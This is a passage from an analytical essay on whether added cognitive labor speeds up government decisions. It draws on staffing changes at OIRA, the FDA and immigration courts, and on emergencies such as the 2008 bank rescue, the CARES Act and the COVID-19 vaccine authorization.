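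The delay over missing standards is the one most likely to have been caused by unfinished analysis. Experts have to work out how to test a hiring system for accuracy or bias, then write the tests down precisely. But standards committees also need consensus among national delegations, and companies with money at stake take part. Many companies also wanted more time for other reasons. Faster drafting would probably have helped, but nobody outside the committees can say by how much.

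California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive AI models, in August 2024, less than seven months after its introduction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he criticized the bill for focusing on the size of models instead of the risks of their use, and called for rules based on evidence. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on transparency.

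It is unclear from the dates whether a lack of analysis caused the year's delay, because both the evidence and the bill had changed by the time the governor signed. SB 1047 had faced strong opposition from technology companies and from prominent members of the governor's own party, and SB 53 dropped some of what they disliked most. The experts needed about nine months, and AI could have shortened their work. But even if their report had taken a week, legislators would still have had to write a new bill and pass it.

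New York's case is clearer. The legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also covers developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The bill was complete before this six-month wait, and the visible result of the wait was the compromise on those amendments.

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The ban had needed hardly any analysis to write, and its supporters could have had the text redrafted in seconds, but they lacked the votes. States worried about losing their powers, and senators in both parties objected.

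## What happened when agencies gained or lost analysts

The dates on a file or a bill show how long a decision took, but not how long it would have taken with more people working on it. Changes in staffing provide better evidence of that, especially when an agency's procedures and opponents stay much the same.

### Reviewers at the White House

OIRA is a small office that reviews significant rules from most of the executive branch. In the decades after 1981, its staff shrank by 33% while the staff of the regulatory agencies grew by 96%, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget Report*. Roll Call's *More Resources for Regulatory Review Would Benefit Consumers* (2013) put the ratio at 5,000 agency employees for each person at OIRA, although many of those employees do work that doesn't involve writing rules, such as inspections.

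*Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) examined more than 22,000 regulations that OIRA had reviewed. Politics influenced how long the reviews took, but reviews were also longer when OIRA was understaffed and overworked. At those times, presidents were less able to speed up the rules they cared about most.

The finding about priority rules bears on the dispute over political will because, if will were enough, a president could hurry a rule through an office that answers to the White House, however few people worked there. Even a tiny staff can review one rule ahead of the others. But presidents have many priorities, which often involve complicated rules, and the same few analysts may have to read them all. In that case, the rules need both will and labor, and more of one can't fully replace the other.

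OIRA's staffing doesn't change at random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staffing. For example, agencies rush to finish rules at the end of a presidency, which brings a heavy workload and political pressure at the same time. New staff could also speed up work other than analysis. The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025) lists three functions for the office: checking agencies' economic analyses, coordinating with other agencies, and making sure that rules fit the president's priorities.

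Adding reviewers could save only a little time, because formal review is a small part of the whole process. By Legal Planet's figures, if a larger staff cut the review in half, a rule that takes 30 months would come out less than four weeks sooner. Some of the review time may also be worth keeping, since research that Roll Call describes found that agencies' analysis tended to be better when reviews were longer.

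### Policy staff across the government

Agencies do most of the work on a rule, so their staffing should matter more than OIRA's. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, used federal personnel records to score 261 agencies on their capacity to make policy. The score reflects the size, expertise and experience of each agency's policymaking workforce. The Securities and Exchange Commission scores high, for instance, and the Department of Homeland Security scores low.

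Bednar then followed 5,161 rules that agencies proposed during the first terms of Presidents George W. Bush, Obama and Trump. Agencies finished about 64% of them before the term ended, on average about ten months after proposing them. Bednar estimates that the chance of an agency finishing a pending rule at any given moment was 57% higher if its capacity was one standard deviation above average, and about 26% lower if its capacity was one standard deviation below.

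If a rule's chance of finishing stays constant over time, a 57% higher chance shortens the average wait by 36%, from ten months to about six and a half. The typical effect may be smaller, because in Bednar's model capacity matters less in agencies that are more independent of the president or further from the president's politics. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that, for an agency that is average in both respects, one standard deviation more capacity raises the chance of finishing by about 20%. That would shorten a ten-month wait to a little over eight months.

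Bednar concludes that presidential control made no meaningful difference to whether a low-capacity agency finished a rule, although only some versions of the statistical model show a clear link between capacity and the effect of control. The conclusion agrees with what Bolton and colleagues found at OIRA.

The study compares different agencies. Capacity scores barely changed from year to year, so Bednar could not estimate the effect of a change within one agency, such as hiring more people. The Securities and Exchange Commission differs from Homeland Security in much more than the experience of its staff, and the model can adjust for only some of the differences. The study also counts only the time between the proposal and the agency's final submission to OIRA, which leaves out the research done before the proposal, where additional analysts might have helped most.

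High-capacity agencies also took on more work, proposing about nine more significant rules per presidential term than agencies of average capacity. The average agency proposed around 16. The Forest Service responded to its shortage of specialists by starting fewer projects. An agency that gains analysts may therefore use many of them to take on more rules, so each rule would speed up less than the hiring alone would suggest.

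### Drug reviewers funded by drug companies

The best-studied increase in staff was at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. By the early 1990s, approvals lagged because the agency lacked staff. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The fee for an application with clinical data began at $100,000 and reached $573,500 by 2004. In return, the FDA agreed to review and act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve. Congress later cut the twelve-month limit to ten.

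Drug approvals became much faster. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) calculated the average time from application to approval in four periods, using data on 662 approvals.

| Period | Mean (months) | Median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1986 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–1992 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| 1992–1997, under the first fee law | 18.6 | 15.2 |
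| 1997–2002, after its renewal | 16.1 | 12.3 |

Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the law. Berndt and colleagues estimated that if that trend had continued without the law, approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002, after adjusting for changes in the kinds of drugs under review. They actually fell to 14.2, so the law accounts for about 6 of the 10 months saved.

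That estimate covers the law as a whole, which brought money and deadlines at the same time. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, looked at staffing directly, using 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of money for staff also seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or drug companies.

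Most of the applications in that study date from before the fee law, when the FDA had no comparable deadlines. The review staff had also been growing for about five years when the law took effect, according to HealthDay's *Drug Company Fees to FDA Don't Buy Special Treatment*. Both facts make it easier to separate the effect of staff from the effect of deadlines. But staffing rose and review times fell over much the same years, so part of the estimated effect of staffing could be due to other changes, such as pressure from AIDS patients to approve drugs for life-threatening illnesses faster.

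The economist Mary Olson found that reviews took longer when workload was higher, even after the fee law had increased the FDA's resources, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a survey of earlier research. We would expect this if reviewers' time was still scarce. A chance overlap between rising staff numbers and falling review times over a couple of decades would not explain why busier reviewers were slower.

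Staff numbers don't explain everything about the FDA's speed. Manhattan Institute's *A Chance to Speed Up FDA Drug Approvals?* describes research showing that the cancer and antiviral divisions approved drugs faster than the heart, kidney and neurology divisions, even after accounting for drug complexity. The institute attributes part of the gap to public pressure. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the fee law to 9.9 months after a 2012 law, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. But by then Congress had changed the rules as well as the budget, and more than half of the new drugs benefited from special designations or pathways.

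### Where additional reviewers stopped helping

Berndt and colleagues point out that the FDA generally met its goals under the fee law, yet approved only 14% of standard drugs within twelve months in the law's first five years. One in ten approvals took 42 months or more. This was possible because the agency could meet a deadline by sending a letter that listed the problems with an application, without making a final decision. FDA reviewers could send that letter sooner, but the company itself still had to run any missing tests, fix the other problems and apply again.

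Approval times also fell more slowly as the program continued. Berndt and colleagues estimate that the law reduced them by about 7.6% a year in its first five years and 3.6% a year in the next five, even though annual fee income kept growing and by 2002 was more than five times its 1993 level. The easiest savings may have come first, and some of the later money may have gone to higher costs or additional work.

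We can't use the staffing estimate to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase in cognitive labor, because another constraint would bind long before then. At a reduction of 3.3 months for every 100 people, about 430 more staff would have brought the 2002 average of 14.2 months down to zero, which is impossible because companies would still need time to answer the FDA's questions. The estimate only describes the effect of adding a few hundred people to an agency of a certain size.

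A very large increase in analytic capacity might also save time in ways that a small one can't. No agency hires enough people to check every company's application before the company submits it. If analysis were almost free, companies could find many of the problems themselves, and the FDA would have less reason to send applications back. The historical estimates can't show how much time that would save, because no drug agency has operated under those conditions.

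### Speed that came from deadlines

Deadlines can speed up a decision without adding labor. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that FDA approvals clustered just before review deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the rush leaves too little time at the end of a review, when the agency decides what the label should say about risks.

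Reviewers may spend longest on the drugs that worry them most, in which case the late approvals would have been riskier anyway. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing similar drugs, but they could match only on what the records contain. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A related study in 2008 put withdrawals at 5.5 times the usual rate and "black box" warnings, the most serious kind, at 4.4 times, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). The study set off a debate with FDA officials.

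If the deadlines caused even some of these problems, part of the FDA's speed came from cutting deliberation short, and its experience overstates what labor alone achieved. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter concluded that Congress should pay for more staff and rely less on deadlines. Deadlines might still do more good than harm, according to the 2012 study, because patients get useful drugs sooner.

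### A regulator that lost its only reviewer

The Caribbean Regulatory System, which assesses medicines for countries in the region, had one full-time technical officer in 2017. The post was vacant from that December until a replacement started in March 2018. *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* compares 2017 with 2018.

| Median time | 2017 (days) | 2018 (days) |
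|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | 14.5 | 48 |
| Scientific assessment | 37 | 66 |
| Total time to approval | 57.5 | 148 |

After the office lost one person who read and judged applications, the total time rose by a factor of 2.6. The regulator approved a similar number of medicines in both years, so a much heavier workload is unlikely to be the cause. Waiting time grew by a larger factor than assessment time, as queueing theory would lead us to expect when an office loses capacity. According to the evaluation, the types of applications also changed, which may have made them slower to assess. Still, few cases come closer to isolating the effect of cognitive labor.

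### Immigration courts

US immigration judges also decide a defined question, whether the government may deport someone, in a long line of similar cases. Bednar cites a backlog of 3,747,675 cases in February 2025 and concludes that the courts lack the personnel to decide them all. Yet the agency that runs the courts scores fairly high on capacity to make policy. It can have enough people to write rules but far too few to hear cases, because policy analysts can't stand in for judges.

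Hiring judges has not cleared the immigration court backlog. The GAO reported in 2017 that the number of judges grew by 17% between 2006 and 2015, while the number of cases they completed each year fell by 31%. Judges were postponing more hearings, some because the immigrant needed time to find a lawyer or because the government had not finished its background checks. Judges would have had to postpone those hearings however quickly they could read the files.

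The number of judges more than doubled between 2016 and 2024, and the courts eventually completed far more cases a year. The backlog still grew about sevenfold because new cases arrived even faster. The additional judges evidently helped, since the backlog would have been larger without them, but people entering it saw no improvement. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed dozens of judges, yet the backlog shrank by several hundred thousand cases as far fewer new ones came in.

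A change in a backlog is therefore poor evidence of what additional staff do. The Caribbean comparison is more informative because the number of approvals stayed about the same. In the immigration courts, waiting time depended more on whom the government chose to arrest and charge than on how many judges it chose to employ.

### Congress cuts its own staff

In 1995, the new Republican majority in the House of Representatives cut committee staff by about a third. The same year, Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology for more than two decades. If a shortage of analysis limited how fast the House could legislate, these cuts should have slowed it down.

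The House moved unusually fast at first. Republicans had campaigned on ten promises called the Contract with America, and the House voted on all of them within 100 days, passing every part except term limits for members of Congress. Party members had prepared the bills during the campaign, which left the committees less work, and the majority was united behind a new leader. Many of the bills then stalled in the Senate or were vetoed. For instance, senators who opposed a balanced-budget amendment to the Constitution blocked it without needing a better estimate of its effects.

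One burst of activity can't show that the cuts did no harm. A committee with fewer experts may write worse laws or depend more on lobbyists for information, and these effects could take years to appear. The record deadlock that Binder found in 1999 and 2000 came after the cuts, but the parties were also moving further apart, and her figures don't separate the two causes.

Besides doing analysis, committee staff negotiate with other offices and know which members might accept a compromise. Losing an experienced aide can therefore make agreement harder even if somebody else can do the aide's research. This is another reason Congress is a weaker test than a drug agency.

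### The federal cuts of 2025

The US government lost about a tenth of its civilian employees in 2025, through dismissals, early retirements and paid leave for those who agreed to resign. The administration wanted agencies to repeal rules quickly while they were losing the people who would do that work. Bednar would expect presidents to struggle in much this situation, as would Bolton and colleagues.

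The early signs are consistent with that expectation. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* describes agencies missing the dates in the administration's first regulatory agenda, which had come out late. OIRA responded by limiting its reviews of deregulatory actions to 28 days, and to 14 days for some repeals. The White House also urged agencies to skip notice and comment when repealing rules. These measures shortened White House review and removed procedural steps, but did not replace lost analysts.

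The missed dates don't prove that the cuts caused the delay. The agenda may have been unrealistic, and courts repeatedly blocked the administration's proposals. OIRA also reviewed fewer rules in 2025 than the year before, but this is weak evidence about the effect of staffing. An administration that wants fewer rules will probably send fewer to review, and the number often differs between the first and last years of a presidency.

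In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA but spare drug reviewers. In June, KalVista Pharmaceuticals reported that the FDA would miss its deadline for deciding on the company's treatment for a rare swelling disorder because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The agency approved the drug in early July, a few weeks late. One late decision can't establish a trend, and the FDA had missed deadlines before the cuts. But reviewers depend on employees whose work may not look like analysis, such as those who schedule meetings and manage files.

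### Which work speeds up

Additional staff seem to help most when an office makes a well-defined judgment on a queue of similar cases. Drug review fits well because the FDA knows what an application should contain, trained reviewers can begin work soon after they arrive, and they can start on the next file when they finish one. The Caribbean regulator also fits, and losing one person there had a large effect.

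Immigration courts handle similar cases and make a defined judgment, but judges often have to wait for other people before they can decide, and cases have arrived faster than the courts could complete them. Even for such work, more labor shortens the wait only if it lets the office keep up with new cases and the office can finish most of them without outside help. The FDA can write a review letter on its own, but it depends on the company when an application needs repair.

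Additional labor can evidently speed up unusual and controversial work too, once someone in authority has decided to go ahead. Bednar found that agencies with more capable staff finished rules sooner, even though federal rules differ a great deal from one another. OSHA's unusually large team finished the contested ergonomics standard quickly. In both cases, though, much of the politics had already taken place. Bednar's data begin when an agency publishes a proposal, and OSHA's leaders had made the standard their priority before they assigned the staff.

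The pattern may also partly reflect what researchers can measure. They can time a drug approval from start to finish and compare it with hundreds of others. An analyst who persuades a minister to take up a neglected problem may save several years, but no database records the avoided delay. The evidence is therefore strongest for work where additional labor was most likely to help, and thin for the early stage when leaders decide what deserves their attention.

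## What emergencies show about how fast governments can act

When an agency hires analysts, researchers can see the effect of extra cognitive labor while the politics stay roughly the same. An emergency is closer to the reverse, because reluctant leaders and their opponents may change their minds within days while the number of government analysts barely changes. If analysis were what normally delayed decisions, sudden agreement should not make governments much faster unless they also chose to do less analysis.

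Emergencies change other things too, but the dates are well documented, and we often know how much work officials had done before agreement came.

### Fifteen days to rescue the banks

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and panic spread through the US financial system. Phillip Swagel, the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy at the time, describes the response in *The Financial Crisis* (2009). The vote counts come from *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*, by Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation.

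| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| March–April | Treasury staff write and revise a memo of rescue options |
| September 15–16 | Lehman files for bankruptcy; the Federal Reserve rescues the insurer AIG |
| September 18 | Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke ask congressional leaders for $700 billion |
| September 20 | The Treasury sends Congress a three-page proposal |
| September 29 | The House rejects the bill, 228 to 205 |
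| October 1 | The Senate passes its own version, 74 to 25 |
| October 3 | The House passes the Senate's version, 263 to 171, and President Bush signs it |
| October 13 | The heads of the nine largest banks agree to take government capital |

Congress turned the Treasury's three-page proposal into a 451-page law in 15 days. Staff evidently could produce a long legal text that quickly when their leaders wanted one.

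The House rejected the bailout bill, then passed it four days later. Stock prices fell almost 9% on the day of the first vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession* describes heavy lobbying between the two votes, during which Senate leaders added tax breaks and other sweeteners. The bill gained 58 votes in the House. Its core, the authority to buy $700 billion of troubled assets, had not changed, so a lack of analysis is a poor explanation for the first defeat.

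But the fall in the market also gave members information. Members who doubted the Treasury's warnings on Monday morning had reason to believe them by the evening. If a trusted forecast had persuaded them beforehand, the House might have passed the bill the first time. The votes don't show how many members switched because they came to believe the warnings, how many because they feared blame, and how many because of the tax breaks.

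A calmer episode earlier that year also suggests that agreement can come quickly when both sides want it. The administration proposed a package of tax rebates in early January 2008, and it became law in mid-February. Swagel recalls that Treasury staff reported one morning that a compromise could be weeks away, and that the House leadership agreed to the details that evening. The administration had stopped demanding the kind of tax cuts Democrats opposed, and Democratic leaders wanted an achievement because they had accomplished little in their first year in control of Congress.

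### The CARES Act

By March 1, 2020, the Congress elected in 2018 had enacted only 116 laws. Close to half were uncontroversial measures such as renaming post offices, according to Georgetown's Government Affairs Institute's *Congress in Crisis is Congress at Work*. As COVID-19 spread across the country, the same divided Congress passed three emergency laws, which Crowell & Moring's *Summary of COVID-19 (Coronavirus) Stimulus Legislation* (2020) dates to March 6, 18 and 27. The third, the CARES Act, provided $2.2 trillion in relief, about three times the size of the 2008 rescue.

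Senate Republicans introduced their version of the CARES Act on March 19, and President Trump signed the final law eight days later. Bargaining took at least half of that time. On March 21, negotiators could not agree on worker protections or on limits on stock buybacks by companies that took the money, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A procedural vote failed the next day, and the S&P 500 fell about 3% on March 23, Business Insider reported. Senate leaders announced a deal early on March 25, and the Senate passed it 96 to 0 that day. The House approved it by voice vote two days later.

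Good Authority's *Congress moved quickly on the massive emergency spending bill* (2020) attributes the speed to members' fear of being blamed for doing nothing. A fourth law followed in April. Good Authority's later analysis, *Congress and Trump have produced four emergency pandemic bills*, describes how party leaders controlled the bargaining even more tightly than usual and other members went along. The formal rules had not changed, but in practice fewer people had to agree on the details.

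The two parties soon stopped agreeing on how much to spend and on what. In May 2020 the House drafted and passed another relief bill, worth about $3 trillion, but the Senate never voted on it. The next large relief law came in December, eight months after the fourth law, even though the pandemic was still getting worse and Congress had much the same staff as in March.

### A vaccine in eleven months

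Developing a vaccine usually takes years. For COVID-19, US regulators authorized one 11 months after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11 | Chinese authorities share the sequence |
| January 13 | Scientists at Moderna and the National Institutes of Health settle the design of Moderna's vaccine |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives it |
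| May 15 | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| July 27 | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large final-stage trials |
| November 20 | Pfizer and its partner BioNTech ask the FDA for emergency authorization |
| December 10 | The FDA's outside advisers vote 17 to 4 in favor |
| December 11 | The FDA authorizes the Pfizer vaccine |

Companies normally finish one stage of development before paying for the next, partly to limit their losses if a vaccine fails. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how they overlapped the stages instead. Every company that had started its final-stage trial by January 2021 did so before finishing its first-stage trial. Some ran animal studies alongside human trials, and companies began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The government reduced the companies' financial risk, for example by agreeing to buy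 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion.

One company told GAO that it might normally take six months to review data from a second-stage trial before starting the third. The review took three weeks for the COVID-19 vaccine. Reviewing trial data is cognitive labor, and the company sped it up without today's AI systems. It probably gave the work priority and accepted more risk, which suggests that much of the usual six months is waiting or caution.

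The FDA's review took 21 days, while its usual goal for a priority drug application is six months. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) lists a team of 14, with separate reviewers for areas such as clinical results, toxicology, statistics and manufacturing. FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn said, in a transcript published by Rev (2020), that staff had worked around the clock, including weekends and holidays. The agency therefore used more cognitive labor per day without hiring a new workforce.

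Longer hours can't explain the whole difference, since doubling them would only cut a six-month review to three months. An emergency authorization also requires less evidence than full approval. The FDA granted the Pfizer vaccine full approval in August 2021, about three months after the company finished applying for it.

Even so, the 21 days were only about 6% of the time from the genetic sequence to the authorization. By Amdahl's law, an instant review would have made the whole process about 1.07 times as fast. Three weeks can matter a lot in a pandemic, but the initial supply was only 6.4 million doses. The rest of the process included growing and testing materials, recruiting about 44,000 volunteers, and waiting for enough of them to catch the disease. Pfizer's main result rested on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group.

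Manufacturing was slow too, and even a determined government could not immediately add factories or trained workers. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million of the 300 million doses that Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce, the first of which were due that month. One manufacturer told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

### Plans that were ready before the crisis

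The Treasury had an outline of a bank rescue months before Congress would consider one. According to Brookings (2018), Paulson asked his staff in February 2008 to work on options with the Federal Reserve. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March, Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo that became known as the "break the glass" plan. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* describes how they and Paulson took it to Bernanke in April.

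Under the memo's four options, the government could buy the banks' bad assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. The memo proposed a fund of $500 billion. But the economy was still growing, and Treasury officials saw no chance that Congress would approve any of this until Paulson and Bernanke could say that the financial system was about to collapse. When they could say so, in September, the staff returned to the same four options. A substantial part of the analysis had been done about five months before approval seemed possible.

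This delay does not refute Shulman's claim that trusted AI advice could have brought earlier action on COVID-19, because the Treasury never gave Congress a confident early warning. The Treasury's forecasts were too mild. In February it predicted that unemployment would reach 5.5% to 6% by the end of the year, or at least 6.5% if the financial trouble got worse than expected. The rate reached 7.2% in December. A better forecast might have persuaded Paulson to ask sooner, but legislators would still have had to believe it.

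Preparation also did not settle the final design. Paulson first planned to buy assets, partly because he disliked government ownership of banks. Swagel thinks a request to buy stakes in them would have won no Republican votes in the House. As the markets got worse in October, Paulson switched to buying stakes anyway, which the law allowed. Treasury staff had planned to match private investments, but few private investors were left. The staff worked out new terms in four days, from an early draft to a finished offer.

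Officials can therefore do a lot of analysis very quickly when they have to, and they don't always need a finished plan to act fast. The main value of a plan may be that it improves fast decisions. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, suggest designing bank assistance in advance so that its terms can be more thoughtful and less political. The CARES Act also borrowed from earlier work. LegBranch's *How Congress made the Secretary of the Treasury the boss* describes its $500 billion fund for struggling businesses as largely a return to the methods of 2008.

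The vaccines, though, depended on earlier research that no agreement in Washington could have supplied in March 2020. *SARS-CoV-2–Specific Vaccine Candidates* credits three decades of progress in several fields for their speed and quality. Moderna could help settle a design within two days because researchers already had a method for delivering genetic instructions to cells. One company already had more than ten animal toxicology studies of vaccines made by the same method and did not repeat them for COVID-19.

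The 2008 memo had two main authors, so the Treasury did not need AI to prepare for a crisis it already feared. But few governments have the staff to prepare for hundreds of less likely emergencies. AI systems could draft a plan and legal text for each, and update both whenever the law or the figures changed. If the Treasury had gone to Congress with a complete bill instead of three pages, it might have saved several days and avoided some mistakes.

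Leaders would still have to use the plans. White House staff wrote a pandemic playbook in 2016, and the administration in office in 2020 set it aside. A plan must also fit what legislators will accept when the emergency comes, which is hard to predict. And some preparation requires laboratory work, equipment or stockpiles, which better drafting can't replace.

### Environmental reviews in two weeks

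In 2025 the US government sped up some permits by changing the required steps. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, and in April the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that limited environmental assessments to about 14 days and full environmental impact statements to about 28. Unlike the bank panic, the declaration did not win over opponents. The department had new rules and political will at the top, while the federal workforce was shrinking.

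The first project was the Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine in Utah. Its owner applied in April, and the Interior Department announced on May 12 that it would review the mine under the new procedures. The department announced its approval 11 days later, on May 23 (Interior Department, 2025). On May 30 it said it would put three geothermal projects through the same process, according to Mondaq's *DOI Exercises Authority Under Novel Emergency Authorities to Approve Uranium Mine*.

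Velvet-Wood was an unusually easy case, so its 11-day review is not fairly comparable to the Forest Service's median environmental assessment, which took 445 days, about 40 times as long. Companies had already mined part of the site, and E&E News' *An 11-day NEPA review* reports that Interior was approving an updated version of a plan filed in 1981. As with the bank rescue, officials had earlier work to build on.

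The fast approval also sped up only part of the process of opening a mine. MacGregor (2025) praises the Velvet-Wood decision in *Permitting Purgatory*, a memo for Republican members of a House committee. According to the memo, US mines take an average of 29 years to go from discovery to production, with permits accounting for almost a decade. Even if all permits took 11 days, most of those years would remain.

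Critics call the approval illegal. In May 2025, 15 states sued over the president's emergency declaration, arguing that he exceeded his powers and that agencies were using the declaration to bypass environmental and historic protections. Perkins Coie's *DOI Exercises Authority Under Novel Emergency Authorities to Approve Uranium Mine* notes that the suit names the president, the Army Corps of Engineers and a historic preservation council. The suit does not directly challenge the mine, but a ruling against the declaration could weaken the legal basis for Interior's fast reviews.

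In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court told lower courts to give agencies substantial deference on what an environmental impact statement should cover. The decision may also make a short review easier for the department to defend, but it would not address the argument that there was no emergency.

The Velvet-Wood mine is good evidence that an order can remove most of the usual delay in a review. It provides little evidence on whether the usual review contains unnecessary work, because the mine's effects on its surroundings will take years to appear. *Trump administration expedites permitting for Utah uranium mine to a two-week process* (Cabrera, 2025) reports environmental advocates' warnings that mistakes could permanently contaminate water and lead to more red tape later.

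### Thirty-four years of climate analysis

Governments have had plenty of analysis of climate change but little agreement about it. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the warming trend was not natural variation. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the same year to assess the research, and by 2022 it had completed or nearly completed six rounds of reports.

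The US Congress moved much more slowly. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. In 2009 the House narrowly passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress passed the first US law to spend heavily on cutting emissions, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022, 34 years after Hansen's testimony.

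The Inflation Reduction Act passed almost as fast as the 2008 bank rescue once the last senator it needed had agreed. Democrats held 50 of the Senate's 100 seats and needed every one of those votes, so Joe Manchin of West Virginia could stop the bill. The House had passed an earlier version in November 2021, and Manchin came out against it the next month. On July 27, 2022, he and the Senate majority leader announced a deal on a smaller bill, and President Biden signed it 20 days later. Staff had drafted many of the climate provisions the year before.

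The state of research played some part in the delay. In 1988 scientists knew much less about how fast the planet would warm, and solar power was very expensive. Cheaper clean energy later let Congress offer subsidies instead of making fossil fuels cost more, which many legislators found easier to accept. AI could make agreement easier in the same way by speeding up the invention of cheaper technology, which is different from giving governments better advice about a problem they have already studied for decades.

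The contrast with the bank rescue also reflects when and where the harm from each threat falls. Members of Congress saw the market fall within hours of voting against the rescue. Most of the damage from ignoring climate change comes decades later, and much of it happens in other countries. A perfect forecast of that damage would not have changed who had to pay and when.

The agreement also did not last. No Republican voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. Grand Canyon Trust's *Interior Rushes Approval of Velvet-Wood Uranium Mine in Utah* notes that President Trump later pressed his party to remove the act's incentives for renewable energy. A law he signed in July 2025 ended many of them early.

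### The costs of haste

The CARES Act probably has the largest measured costs. To send money out quickly, Congress let many people certify their own eligibility for unemployment benefits. GAO later estimated fraud in pandemic unemployment programs at $100 billion to $135 billion. The Small Business Administration's inspector general flagged more than $200 billion of the agency's pandemic loans and grants as potentially fraudulent, though the agency thought the likely fraud was far smaller.

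The same haste left out some people the law was meant to help. Millions of poor households did not normally file tax returns and had to send in a form to get their direct payments. Brookings' *Careful or careless* warned that many would not, as had happened with the payments in 2008 and 2009.

Checking claims and finding eligible people are both cognitive labor. If AI systems had been able to compare applications with tax and employment records in seconds, the government might have paid almost as quickly and lost much less, though agencies would have needed usable records and permission to share them. In an emergency, faster analysis may therefore be most valuable for keeping safeguards that officials would otherwise drop.

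The Treasury lost some public trust over the bank rescue. Its three-page proposal would have prevented courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions, which caused an uproar. Swagel considers the proposal's brevity a communications mistake. Congress responded with several layers of oversight. When Paulson switched from buying assets to buying stakes in banks, many people suspected that he had misled them. Swagel maintains that Paulson was responding to the markets, but admits that the Treasury explained its decisions badly. He also writes that nearly every Treasury action had effects that officials had not fully foreseen. Swagel took part in the decisions he defends, so these admissions are more persuasive than his defense of the policy.

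Waiting for an emergency also had a downside. To win votes, Paulson and Bernanke had to tell Congress in public that the economy was in grave danger. Swagel believes that these warnings, together with Congress's visible failure to respond, helped persuade families and businesses to stop spending, although he does not know how large the effect was.

The vaccine trials suggest that speed need not greatly reduce the quality of a decision. The Pfizer trial was large, and the FDA insisted on a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, despite a public dispute with the White House. The vaccine was 95% effective in the trial, and severe allergic reactions were rare, at about 11 per million doses early in the rollout. Even so, *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes public concern that developers had cut corners to move so quickly.

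Political pressure gave people another reason to worry. *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use* (Mezher, 2020) describes reports that the White House chief of staff told Hahn to authorize the vaccine by the end of the day or risk losing his job. Hahn disputed that account. The FDA's top vaccine official had expected a decision within days to a week of the advisers' meeting, and it came after one day. The pressure saved at most a few days, and it made the FDA look less independent when it was asking people to trust its judgment.

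### Emergencies that got no rescue

These cases make emergencies seem more likely to produce agreement than they are, because people remember the emergencies in which governments acted. The financial crisis also included a wave of home foreclosures. In October 2007, Treasury staff drafted a proposal to reduce struggling borrowers' interest payments. Swagel recalls little support in Congress for helping people who had bought homes they could never have afforded. Even after Congress approved the $700 billion, the Treasury wanted to save the money for the banks. The Obama administration adopted a refined version of the proposal in March 2009, 17 months after the first draft.

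The homeowners and the banks were in trouble during the same crisis, and the Treasury had prepared plans for both. Congress and the Treasury found the banks' claim more urgent and easier to justify, and the homeowners waited. Someone who studied only the bank rescue would miss that a government can have a good plan in an emergency and still delay.

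## What AI has done to the speed of government work so far

Too many things change at once in an emergency to isolate the effect of faster analysis. Agencies that have started using AI offer a more direct test. They usually report the hours staff saved on a task, but people waiting for a decision care about how many days it takes from start to finish.

### Minutes saved in British offices

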